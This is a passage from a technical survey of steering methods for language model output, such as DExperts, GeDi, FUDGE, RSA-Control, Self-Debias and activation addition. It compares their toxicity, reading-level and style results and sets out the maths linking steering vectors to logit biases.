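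GeDi needs only two runs of its guiding model per token, however many candidate tokens there are. When a 345-million-parameter model guided a 1.5-billion-parameter one, the time per token rose from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. PPLM, which adjusts the main model's activations repeatedly at each step, took 3.116 seconds per token. DExperts roughly triples the computation if its two extra models are as large as the main one, but they can be much smaller.

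Training can also take little data and compute. Liu and colleagues roughly matched GeDi's reduction in toxicity after training on only about 650 toxic comments, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor. The extra models normally have to split text into the same tokens as the main model, which may be a harder requirement to meet. A score table has the same restriction, but recounting tokens is easier than retraining a model.

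### The toxicity results from 2021

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using GPT-2 Large as the main model. They trained the expert on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the anti-expert on about 160,000 that at least half of the annotators had. They set the strength, α, to 2 and scored the continuations with the Perspective API. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 prompts.

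| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small extra models | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 |
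| DExperts, large extra models | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |

Generating text with only the non-toxic expert hardly reduced toxicity, even though no annotator had labeled any comment in its training data as toxic. Most of the reduction came from subtracting the anti-expert's logits. Small expert and anti-expert models reduced toxicity slightly more than large ones, but the resulting text was less fluent, as measured by perplexity.

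Human raters saw a smaller difference between DExperts and unsteered GPT-2. They judged DExperts less toxic only about 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. This is consistent with the API's scores, because a toxicity probability of 0.520 can mean that only 2.9% of continuations are toxic, and 0.118 that only 0.5% are. Most of the pairs that raters compared would then have contained no toxic text.

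In an earlier test by Gehman and colleagues, vocabulary shifting, which uses fixed token scores, reduced expected maximum toxicity by only 0.05. DExperts reduced it much more, which suggests that context matters a great deal for toxicity, although the two tests aren't directly comparable because they used different training data and strengths.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Perspective scores changed after 2021, so researchers can't compare the old scores with new ones, and instruction-tuned models produce much less toxic text than GPT-2 did. OpenAI's public interface also now returns probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens. It returned 100 when Liu and colleagues used it to steer a GPT-3 model, which reduced the model's expected maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293.

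DExperts also had trouble with rewriting. Liu and colleagues tried using it to change the sentiment of existing text, which they called a preliminary exploration that needed more work. "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment," and a restaurant review that praised the food and criticised the staff became "A very nice restaurant". The experts receive only the new text as input, so they have no information about the source. This may be one reason DExperts did so badly when An and colleagues later used it as a baseline for rewriting articles.

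### Effects on minority language

The two 2021 studies of detoxification found extra harm to African American English and to text about minorities, and these methods may cause it too. An auxiliary model can treat a word differently in different sentences, which should avoid some of the damage a table does. In Liu and colleagues' opening example, the text so far is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", and the toxic model gives "her" more weight than "his". DExperts lowers the probability of "her" here because the next words could describe an assault, but it doesn't have to do so in a sentence about a prize-winner. SWAI's toxicity table ranks "her" among the most toxic tokens, so it lowers the word relative to other tokens in every sentence.

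But context doesn't remove bias from the labels. Suppose annotators often marked harmless comments in a dialect as toxic, so that a common dialect word has a probability of 4% under the anti-expert and 2% under the expert. With an α of 2, DExperts divides the word's odds by about 4, so the chatbot avoids the dialect even when its user speaks it. An anti-expert might even suppress a dialect more than a table would, because it can learn the dialect's grammar as well as its vocabulary.

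Liu and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity classifiers have this kind of bias, which is why they added the human ratings. However, those ratings compare the toxicity, fluency and relevance of continuations in general. They don't show whether DExperts makes the model worse at writing in a dialect or less likely to mention some groups. A direct test would measure perplexity on harmless text in different dialects, with and without steering.

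### Conversation for beginners

The best test of FUDGE on reading level involves spoken conversation in Japanese. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier on sentences labelled with the five levels of a standard Japanese proficiency test. At each step, the classifier scored the 50 most likely tokens, and the program combined the two sets of logits:

new logit = λ × classifier's logit + (1 − λ) × model's logit

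They compared this with a simple prompt, with a detailed prompt that included a sample dialogue and 100 expressions the learner knew, and with generating five replies and choosing the one with the easiest vocabulary. All four methods ran on Qwen2.5 72B.

The automatic test used 75 simulated conversations between a tutor model and a student model. It used vocabulary lists to measure the share of words above the learner's level. In the human test, six university students had a six-turn conversation with each version and said after each reply whether they had understood its overall meaning.

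| Method | Words above level, simulated | Reply length in tokens, simulated | Replies understood by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 15.7% | 104 | 39.4% |
| Detailed prompt | 14.4% | 128 | 58.3% |
| Easiest of five replies | 14.7% | 107 | 58.3% |
| FUDGE, λ = 0.8 | 13.3% | 76 | 83.3% |

The students also rated FUDGE as the least effort to talk to and almost as natural as the easiest of five replies (7.33 compared with 7.50 out of 10). The replies became harder as the conversation went on with the prompts, but not with FUDGE.

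The count was 30 of 36 replies for FUDGE and 21 of 36 for the detailed prompt. That difference is slightly larger than chance would explain if the replies were independent. But each student contributed six replies per method, and one confusing reply can spoil the next, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Length may explain part of the gain. FUDGE's simulated replies were about 40% shorter than those from the detailed prompt, and a beginner is more likely to understand a short reply. An instruction to answer in one or two sentences would be an easy way to test this.

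In the study's human test, a Japanese readability formula had almost no correlation with whether students understood a reply (−0.17), and a difficulty classifier had a moderate one (0.40). The classifier also rated replies from the detailed prompt as closer to the target level than FUDGE's, although students understood fewer of them. Jin and colleagues recommend using the share of missed words instead, which had a correlation of 0.78. But they calculated this share from words the students had highlighted as unfamiliar, so the correlation is between two judgments by the same person. It doesn't show that the automatic version, which uses vocabulary lists, works as well.

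The formula is also more drastic than the original FUDGE. At a λ of 0.8, it multiplies the model's logits by 0.2, so a token that was 148 times as likely as another becomes only 2.7 times as likely before the classifier has any effect. Perplexity rose surprisingly little, from 4.62 to 5.13. Jin and colleagues think the limit of 50 candidates protected fluency, but the code may also differ from the printed formula.

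### Steering by predicted reading time

Labels for reading level come from editors, teachers or tests. Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, used eye movements instead. People look longer at words that take more effort to process, so a model's predictions of reading times can serve as a control signal.

They trained a small GPT-2 model on recordings of 107 native English speakers. It predicts first-pass reading time, which is how long a reader looks at a word before looking away from it for the first time. The program then does the following:

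1. It takes the eight most likely continuations from the main model, Llama 3.2 3B.
2. The gaze model predicts the reading time of each one.
3. The program multiplies the prediction by a gaze weight and adds the result to the continuation's log-probability.
4. It keeps the best continuations and repeats the process.

The method adjusts the output scores, like a logit bias, and doesn't change the activations. The gaze model expresses reading times in standard deviations. A gaze weight of −2 divides a word's odds by 7.4 relative to a word that takes one standard deviation less time to read.

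Säuberli and colleagues generated stories from six prompts at weights of −2, 0 and 2, and recorded the eye movements of 12 native and 12 advanced non-native readers. The table gives the estimated first-pass reading time per word.

| Readers | Steered to be easier | No steering | Steered to be harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 79 ms | 90 ms | 120 ms |
| Non-native | 117 ms | 130 ms | 178 ms |

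Both groups read the easier stories faster and the harder ones more slowly, and their difficulty ratings followed the same order. Making text harder worked better than making it easier, probably because there is a limit to how easy a word can be. One unsteered story opened with a character who had "always been the bridesmaid, never the bride". At a weight of −2, the idiom became "had come in second place". Weights above 3 or below −3 often made the text repetitive.

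Unlike most studies of reading-level control, this one measured what happened when people read the text. Its main weakness is that it used only six stories at each weight. The statistical analysis accounts for differences between readers but not between stories, so its margins of error are probably too small.

Once Säuberli and colleagues accounted for each word's length and how many people know it, steering with the gaze model had no remaining effect on native readers. For non-native readers, the harder setting still had an 8 ms effect. The gaze model explained 35.5% of the variation in reading times, only slightly more than the 31.4% explained by a simple formula based on word length and frequency. A table that scored words by length and familiarity might therefore do nearly as well as the trained model, at least for first-pass reading time. That measure mostly reflects single words, and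 readers often go back to earlier words when a sentence is complicated. Säuberli and colleagues also tried a measure that includes going back, but their model was much worse at predicting it.

### A re-test of 12 systems

Developers usually test their own method with their own prompts and classifier, so published figures are hard to compare. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran 12 systems on the same four sets of prompts, with three random seeds each. For sentiment and topic, they averaged the outputs of three classifiers. They didn't test reading level, politeness or toxicity.

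| System | Correct sentiment | Correct topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, a learned prefix | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, prompt without examples | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, prompt with two examples | 82.1% | 51.1% |
| BOLT | 63.6% | not tested |
| DExperts | 50.4% | not tested |

DExperts scored 50.4% in the re-test, far below the 95.4% average of the figures Liu and colleagues had reported on one of the same sets of prompts. The re-test's appendix lists an α of 0 for DExperts, which switches off the steering in the published formula and probably explains the drop. Liu and colleagues used 3.2 for positive sentiment and −3.2 for negative. They had chosen those prompts because unsteered GPT-2 continues them positively about half the time, so a system with no steering would score about 50%. Lorandi and Belz don't mention this explanation, but DExperts scored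 between 50.3% and 50.5% on all three classifiers, which is consistent with it.

The error also affects their broader conclusion. They could compare eight results with the original papers.

| System and attribute | Original | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
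| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Lorandi and Belz found a correlation of only 0.31 between the two columns and warned that published claims may substantially misrepresent what systems can do. Without DExperts, which probably wasn't steering, the correlation is about 0.74, so most of the evidence that published figures are nearly useless comes from that one system. Shared tests are still well justified, because several other differences are large and Prior CTG lost about 8 points on both attributes.

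BOLT's result is harder to explain. It learns new logit biases for each text, adjusting them to improve a combined score for the attribute and fluency, which took 22.8 seconds per text for sentiment. Optimising against a classifier doesn't always change the text as intended. In a more extreme case, *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) adjusted a model's internal control code until its classifiers predicted the right attributes, but the generated text matched those attributes only about as often as expected by chance.

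GeDi's accuracy was 97.6% when measured with one classifier but only 81.0% with another. When Lorandi and Belz tested the stricter classifier on labelled reviews, it identified only 73% of the positive ones. GeDi also scored lower on positive sentiment than on negative, so some of its apparent failures may be classifier errors.

Prompting might also have done better with better prompts. In two of the four sets of prompts, including the largest, the example of "positive" sentiment given to the model was a sentence about the cooling of the moon's interior, and the "negative" example was about the size of a sail. Neither sentence expresses a clear sentiment, which could be why adding examples reduced accuracy. The topic prompts asked for text with a "World" topic without explaining that this label means international news. A clearer prompt could shrink GeDi's large lead on the topic task.

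GeDi beat the plain prompt on sentiment by half a point, which is too little to justify training an extra model, and its text had about twice the perplexity of the prompted text. GeDi did need less memory, about 9 GB compared with 138 GB for Llama 2, but Llama 2 came out in 2023, and much smaller models now follow simple instructions well.

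## Control signals from the same model under a second prompt

DExperts gets its control signal by comparing two specially trained models. A single model can supply a similar signal without further training, because its logits change when its prompt changes. A program runs the model on the same unfinished text under two prompts, for example with and without the words "for a child", and uses the difference in logits as the bias. This method doesn't require collecting labelled texts or counting their tokens. However, each generated token requires at least one extra model run, and the method works only if the description in the prompt shifts the model's logits as intended.

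### One word under two prompts

Suppose a model is summarising a news article for a child and has written "The singer is". The program also runs the model on these three words under two short prompts that leave out the article, one asking for a story for a primary-school student and the other for a research abstract for a professor. The two candidate words below come from an example in Wang and Demberg's *RSA-Control* (2024), but the figures are invented.

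| Next word | Summary prompt | Child prompt | Professor prompt | Child ÷ professor | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bedridden | 60% | 1% | 3% | 0.33 | 14% |
| sick | 40% | 6% | 2% | 3 | 86% |

Adding the difference in logits multiplies each word's probability by the ratio in the fifth column, so "sick" overtakes "bedridden".

A program can also compare a prompt that includes the description with one that leaves it out:

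new logit = logit without description + λ × (logit with description − logit without description)

The description has no effect when λ is 0, and the result is the same as ordinary prompting when λ is 1. Values above 1 exaggerate whatever the description changed. For example, if "for a child" triples the odds of "sick" against "bedridden", a λ of 3 multiplies them by 27.

### Describing what to avoid

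Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, used a second prompt to reduce toxicity. Their method, Self-Debias, puts a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat:" in front of the unfinished text. Words that become more probable under this prompt are probably the ones to avoid. If a word's probability rises, the program multiplies its original probability by:

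exp(λ × (probability under the normal prompt − probability under the second prompt))

It leaves the other words alone, apart from rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

This formula uses the difference between probabilities, not logits, so it mostly affects common words. At a λ of 50, a word that rises from 10% to 30% under the second prompt gets the maximum penalty, which divides its probability by 100. A word that rises from 0.1% to 1% keeps 64% of its probability, even though its increase was tenfold rather than threefold.

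Asking directly for polite text, for example by describing it as "not racist" in the prompt, can steer the model towards the subject it should avoid. Schick and colleagues point out that language models often handled negation poorly, and that people rarely introduce a text as "not racist" unless it has something to do with racism.

Self-Debias was tested on GPT-2 XL with 1,225 prompts that often lead to toxic text. The Perspective API scored the continuations for six attributes, including toxicity, threats and profanity. On average, 39.4% of the continuations had a given attribute without steering, compared with 17.6% at the strongest setting. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 21.4. Human raters judged continuations of 100 of the prompts and found 39.0% toxic without steering and 19.7% with it. They also rated the steered text slightly more fluent, despite the higher perplexity.

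### RSA-Control and its imagined listener

RSA-Control takes its name from Rational Speech Acts, a theory in which speakers choose words by considering how a listener will interpret them. At each step, the program calculates how strongly a listener would believe that the text is meant for a child:

new belief = old belief × P(word under child prompt) / sum over all prompts of (old belief in that prompt × P(word under that prompt))

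It then multiplies the main model's probability for the word by the new belief raised to the power α, where α sets the steering strength. This is similar to GeDi's calculation, but uses prompts instead of trained labels.

If the listener starts at 50%, "sick" raises the belief to 75% and "bedridden" lowers it to 25%. At an α of 1, the probability of "sick" rises from 40% to 67%. Wang and Demberg use much larger values, between 5 and 25. At an α of 10, the odds of "sick" against "bedridden" grow by a factor of 59,049. But if the earlier text has made the listener 99% sure, the same two words would move the belief only to 99.7% or 97.1%, and the odds would grow by a factor of just 1.3. The steering therefore weakens once the text clearly suits its audience, as the ideal bias should.

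The program also adjusts α at every step:

α = basic strength + extra strength × (content ratio / attribute ratio)

The method computes the two ratios by comparing the most likely tokens with and without steering at the basic strength. The content ratio falls below 1 if steering selects tokens that are less likely under the main model. The attribute ratio rises above 1 if steering increases the listener's confidence. With a basic strength of 10, an extra strength of 10, a content ratio of 0.6 and an attribute ratio of 1.5, α is 14.

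Varying α this way gave a better balance between toxicity and perplexity than a fixed α on three of the four sizes of GPT-2. The published examples don't quite match the formula, though. Under the formula, if steering changes nothing, both ratios are 1 and α should reach its maximum. But in one example, α is at its minimum for the "to" in "I'm not going to", a word that would hardly need steering. The code may differ from the printed formula.

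### The toxicity comparison on GPT-2

Wang and Demberg compared these methods on GPT-2 large, using 1,199 strongly toxic prompts and one 20-token continuation per prompt. The percentages below are shares of continuations that the Perspective API scored above 0.5. They aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues' toxicity probabilities, which are based on 25 continuations per prompt.

| Method | Average over six attributes | Toxicity alone | Perplexity |
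|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22.2% | 51.9% | 27.5 |
| Prompt asking for polite language | 25.1% | 58.4% | 28.8 |
| Self-Debias | 11.1% | 27.8% | 39.3 |
| RSA-Control, α from 10 to 20 | 10.3% | 25.7% | 38.6 |
| RSA-Control, α from 15 to 25 | 8.8% | 22.0% | 42.5 |
| DExperts | 4.1% | 9.8% | 40.5 |
| GeDi | 3.5% | 8.2% | 50.5 |

The polite prompt made the output more toxic, even though the prompt didn't contain the word "not". The two methods that contrast prompts cut average toxicity by at least half, but the methods with trained models did much better. DExperts had less than half the toxicity of RSA-Control's stronger setting and slightly lower perplexity. Wang and Demberg changed the strengths of DExperts and GeDi because the original settings produced unreadable text on these prompts. DExperts might have reduced toxicity further at its original strength.

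RSA-Control's lead over Self-Debias is small. On GPT-2 XL, its weaker setting scored 10.8%, worse than Self-Debias's 9.9%. Human raters judged 28% of RSA-Control's continuations toxic, compared with 39% for Self-Debias and 67% without steering, but they saw only 50 prompts, so chance could explain the gap between the two methods. RSA-Control's signal in this test came from GPT-2 small, whatever the size of the main model, so the test didn't strictly use one model under two prompts.

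Like the 2021 results for DExperts, these figures are mainly of historical interest. The API's scores can also differ widely between studies. The Self-Debias and RSA-Control studies both tested unsteered GPT-2 XL on almost the same prompts, with the same output length and search method, but the Self-Debias study reported severe toxicity in 51.1% of continuations and the RSA-Control study reported it in 10.2%.

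### Summaries for children and professors

To test control of reading level, Wang and Demberg used Llama 2 7B Chat, an instruction-tuned model, to summarise 11,490 news articles. They measured the summaries' Flesch Reading Ease, which uses the same two averages as the Flesch-Kincaid grade but gives easier text a higher score. They also measured ROUGE-L, the overlap with a reference summary.

| Audience and method | Reading ease | ROUGE-L |
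|---|---|---|
| No audience given | 53.6 | 34.6 |
| Primary-school student, prompt | 76.1 | 28.6 |
| Primary-school student, prompt and RSA-Control | 79.6 | 25.0 |
| Professor, prompt | 51.7 | 33.7 |
| Professor, prompt and RSA-Control | 48.8 | 31.0 |

For the child, the prompt alone accounted for 22.5 of the 26 points gained. Steering mattered more for the professor, where the prompt had hardly any effect. A model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning covered a much wider range, from 83.2 for easy summaries to 31.9 for formal ones.

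The program ran the prompts in parallel, so steering made each token take only 18% longer. Memory use rose by 23%. The two control prompts left out the article. When Wang and Demberg included it, steering had trouble improving on the ordinary prompt.

Because the control prompts don't include the article, they can introduce words that don't belong in the summary. In one printed example, the steered summary for a professor calls the National Trust, a British heritage charity, the "National Institute of Trust" and calls its property Ickworth House "Iackworth Hall". It also misspells an art historian's name. "Institute" may have appeared because it is a plausible word in a research abstract. An automatic check of factual consistency found no overall loss from steering. Human raters also scored the summaries about equally faithful, but they read summaries of only 20 articles.

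### Exaggerating a personal detail

*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) applies the with-and-without formula to facts about the user, such as "I am a toddler". Its scale is one lower than the λ above, so −1 removes the fact, 0 is ordinary prompting, and positive values exaggerate its effect. Fifteen people rated how well film descriptions suited a fan of a given genre, and the ratings rose with steering strength (correlation 0.67). The method roughly doubles the computation.

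Exaggerating a fact also exaggerates what the model associates with it. When a "toddler" asked about Newton's second law, a strength of 3 produced giggling and a description of bouncing the child on a knee rather than a clearer explanation. This can exaggerate stereotypes too. At the same strength, the model explained the law to "a white person interested in science" using the example of a toy car, and to "a black person interested in science" using the example of a police officer trying to stop them.

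Negative strengths don't produce the opposite attribute. At −3, "I am weak in STEM" led to an ordinary explanation, not one for an expert. He and colleagues suggest that this is because a description has many opposites, such as being average at science or good at art. Describing both ends of the scale, as RSA-Control does with its child and professor, is safer. Strengths above 4 or below −4 often produced garbled text.

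*SDA* (Xia and Deng, 2026) chooses the steering strength separately for each question. GPT-4.1 scores the model's first answer out of 100, and a lower score leads to stronger steering towards an instruction. Across eight open-weight models, the steered model's win rate against the unsteered model exceeded its loss rate by an average of 64.4 percentage points for helpfulness, but only 11.5 for harmlessness. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so the method may partly be fitting GPT-4.1's preferences.

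### A slider for style

People often know they want a text to be funnier or more formal but find it hard to say by how much. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that turns a word in the prompt, such as "funny", into a slider. The slider sets λ from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5. With several sliders, the program adds up their differences, so each token takes two runs of the model plus one for every slider. Requests for a number of paragraphs or a particular audience change the text of the prompt.

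They first compared the method with prompts such as "formality: 2/7" on Qwen3-8B, using 35 style attributes. A judge model rated each attribute's intensity from 1 to 7. Each step up in the requested level raised the rating by 0.61 with steering and 0.32 with prompting, where 1 would be ideal. (The appendix gives 0.576 and 0.306, and names a different judge.)

This test provides little evidence about the finished slider. It spread seven levels over λ values from −10 to 10, so adjacent levels were 3.3 apart, more than the slider's whole range. Zhang and colleagues chose 3 as the maximum because the effect levelled off at about 3.3, but that was the first positive value they tested, so the effect could have levelled off at a lower one. The judge also rated only intensity, and the test used λ values far outside the range in which He and colleagues got readable text.

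Steering did worse than prompting on five attributes: agreeable, friendly, generous, warm and active. The first four are close to politeness. Instruction-tuned models are usually friendly already, so asking for friendliness may change the logits only slightly, leaving little for the slider to amplify. Steering worked much better for tension and anger.

Twelve people then used the interface and an ordinary chat window to reproduce emails and explanations with set styles. Their texts met an average of 3.61 out of 4 requirements with the interface and 3.31 with chat. They also felt more in control with the interface (6.25 out of 7, compared with 4.08). The interface also suggested wording, highlighted each slider's effects and kept a history of drafts, so steering may not account for all of these differences. One participant had to try a slider's maximum before the settings in between made sense.

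### Personal toxicity profiles

People disagree about what is offensive, so one toxicity setting won't suit everyone. *STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, steers Llama 3.1 8B according to each user's likely sensitivities. One branch of the model represents careful, respectful language, and the other represents language to avoid. The program adds the difference between their logits to the model's normal logits, and the user's profile determines which kind of toxicity to target.

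The profiles come from Perspective scores and PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. Steering reduced the distance from the toxicity target by 12.65% on average, while accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by less than 1%. Trache notes that the profiles are coarse and that people still need to evaluate the results.

*Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), a thesis from the same project, uses a trained classifier instead of a second branch. The method scores 20 candidate tokens at each step for six kinds of toxicity and penalises each kind according to the user's profile. This reduced by 15% to 21% the average difference in Perspective scores between the new response and one the user had accepted. The reductions were largest in the categories with the most weight in a user's profile, and a test that shuffled the weights showed that this pattern was unlikely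 to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the profiles capture what offends people. PRISM's participants mainly rated how helpful a response was, so someone who disliked a toxic response may have disliked it for a reason other than its toxicity. Coroi also found that users with high sensitivity scores tended to have seen more toxic text, so the scores partly measure exposure.

### When the model misunderstands the description

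If a model doesn't connect a description with the right kind of text, the difference in logits is close to zero or points in the wrong direction. A larger λ then exaggerates the mistake. Schick and colleagues tested understanding by asking models whether a text contained each of the six Perspective attributes. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any of them. GPT-2 XL averaged 72.7% accuracy, and T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, averaged 87.3%. The wording also mattered, as the smaller models were again at chance without a definition of "toxic".

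A model can fail such a question and still provide a useful signal. Wang and Demberg compared a text's probability under a toxic and a non-toxic description, and GPT-2 small identified the attributes this way with about 75% accuracy. Larger versions did slightly worse, apparently because they relied too much on the descriptions' exact words. Anyone checking a description before steering should therefore test it on labelled texts, using the same comparison that the steering will use.

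RSA-Control's effect also varies between newer models. With Qwen2 7B, it made summaries for children easier to read (73.3, compared with 67.2 for the prompt alone), but it also made summaries for professors slightly easier, when they should have become harder. With Mistral 7B, it made summaries for professors harder, as intended.

In An and colleagues' experiments with SWAI, asking a base model for a reading level hardly changed its vocabulary, so a second prompt might provide little signal to exaggerate in such models. SWAI's score table doesn't depend on the model understanding an instruction. But An and colleagues didn't compare SWAI with any method that contrasts prompts, so it isn't clear whether its labelled texts are worth the trouble on an instruction-tuned model.

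## Steering activations instead of logits

Two contrasting prompts produce different activations in a model, which lead to different logits. Activation steering records the difference in activations at one layer and adds it back while the model writes. Adding the difference after the last layer acts as a logit bias. Adding it at an earlier layer can affect each sentence differently, but the result is harder to predict. Very few studies have compared steering activations with steering logits on the same attribute.

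### Making a steering vector

One of the simplest methods is Activation Addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. To make text more loving, a program does the following:

1. It runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and records the activations at a chosen layer.
2. It subtracts the second set from the first. The result is a steering vector, with 1,600 numbers per token position in GPT-2 XL.
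3. It multiplies the vector by the steering strength and adds it to the activations for the start of the user's prompt, at the same layer.
4. The remaining layers process the changed activations as usual.

With this vector, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." The vector changed the content as well as the tone, and the resulting sentence doesn't make sense.

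A single pair of words can differ in many ways besides the intended one. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) therefore averages the differences in activations over hundreds of pairs. Both halves of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The program adds the average difference to the activations at every position after the user's prompt. For reading level, the pairs could be elementary and advanced versions of the same article, but neither paper tested this.

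A trained classifier can also supply the direction, though it often finds nearly the same one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two directions for compassion and honesty, using a similarity score that is 1 when they are identical. The scores for compassion were 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model, and those for honesty were 0.94 and 0.80.

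The format of the examples can affect the vector too. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests whether vectors follow an answer's meaning or its place in the list of options. Meaning had more influence halfway through the model, but place had more in later layers.

### A vector after the last layer is a logit bias

A model's last step multiplies its final activations by an output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token. If h is the activations, W the output matrix, v the steering vector and α the steering strength, then:

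W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The first term is the original logits. The second doesn't contain h, so it is the same in every context. It adds a fixed number to each token's logit, just as a score table does.

For the earlier example, "The new rules will", we can use invented activations of only two numbers, (2, 1), and a steering vector of (1, −1). To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each activation by the token's matching weight and adds the results.

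| Token | Row of output matrix | Logit | Shift | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| help | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 66.2% | 44.9% |
| assist | (0.5, 1) | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| facilitate | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9.0% | 44.9% |
| purple | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 | −3 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Real models usually normalise, or rescale, the activations just before this multiplication. A vector added after normalisation shifts the logits by the same amounts in every context, but one added before it shifts them less in contexts where the activations are large.

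Normalisation also removes the prompt's influence on the next token at extreme steering strengths. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that, as α grows, the logits approach fixed values that depend only on the steering vector. A very large constant logit bias restricts the model to the favoured set, but the prompt still affects which of those tokens it chooses.

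### Most logit biases have no matching vector

In the example, no vector can raise only "facilitate" and keep the gaps between the other three logits unchanged. The logits for "help" and "assist" change by the same amount only if the vector's first number is 0. For the logit for "purple" to change by that amount too, the second number must also be 0, and then the vector has no effect.

The same problem occurs in real models. Llama 3.1 8B has activations of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A score table can shift every token's logit independently, while one vector can do so for at most 4,096 tokens, whose shifts then determine the rest.

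This matters most for tokens with similar rows in the output matrix, because any vector shifts their logits by similar amounts. "Please" and "please" probably have similar rows, so it might be hard to find a vector that favours the polite "please" inside a sentence over the ruder "Please" at the start. A table can give the two tokens different scores.

The limit is less severe at a single step. SWAI adjusts the logits of 50 of 100 candidate tokens, and a vector of 4,096 numbers could usually reproduce those shifts. But the vector would also shift the logits of tokens outside the candidate set, and the next step would need a new vector.

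### Earlier layers make the effect depend on context

A vector added at an earlier layer passes through the later layers, which combine it with information about the sentence. It could therefore raise the logit of "stupid" in one sentence and lower it in another, which a vector added at the very end can't do.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) examined this difference in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They trained vectors one layer at a time to improve mathematical reasoning, so their results don't directly concern style. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt without the vector gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement.

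The vector at the second-to-last layer improved accuracy more than the vector at the last layer. It also favoured words about the process of solving a problem, such as "calculations" instead of "solution". Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it bypass the last layer, so the extra improvement came from how the last layer processed it.

Vectors from different earlier layers produced similar average changes in the final activations, with a similarity of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector's change was quite different, with a similarity to the others of only about 0.21.

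A fixed vector can still affect tokens where it isn't needed. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the last-layer vector under greedy search. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector did worse because it kept affecting later tokens. A fixed logit bias towards "Step" would have the same problem. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead trains a model to imitate how a successful prompt changes the activations at each token.

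Finding the right layer usually takes trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7B version of Llama 2 and got the strongest effect around layer 13. Turner and colleagues used a vector to steer GPT-2 XL toward the topic of weddings. They got their best results at layer 6, where over 90% of texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

Other methods choose individual attention heads to steer. These are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked the heads by how well their activations separated good answers from bad ones. Their top 48 heads barely overlapped with the 48 that an older method, ITI, chose for the same purpose. Across the models they tested, their method improved truthfulness scores by an average of 20% over ITI.

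### What happens as the strength increases

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what a mean-difference vector does in a very simple model with one layer and no normalisation. Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

M = average ln P(token) after the positive texts − average ln P(token) after the negative texts

For example, suppose "please" has probabilities of 4% and 1% after two polite texts, and 0.5% after each of two impolite ones. M is then ln 4, or 1.39, so an α of 1 multiplies the odds of "please" by 4 if no other token's logit changes. M measures nearly the same thing as the scores in SWAI's table, but it is computed from the model's predictions instead of word counts.

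The result assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that each concept has its own separate set of tokens. Neither is true of real language, but the formula usefully predicts that most tokens become more likely at first and then less likely, as probability shifts to the tokens with the highest M. Here is an invented example in which M is 1 for "please", 2 for "grateful" and 0 for everything else.

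| α | please | grateful | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 30.5% | 53.0% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 97.0% | 0.4% |

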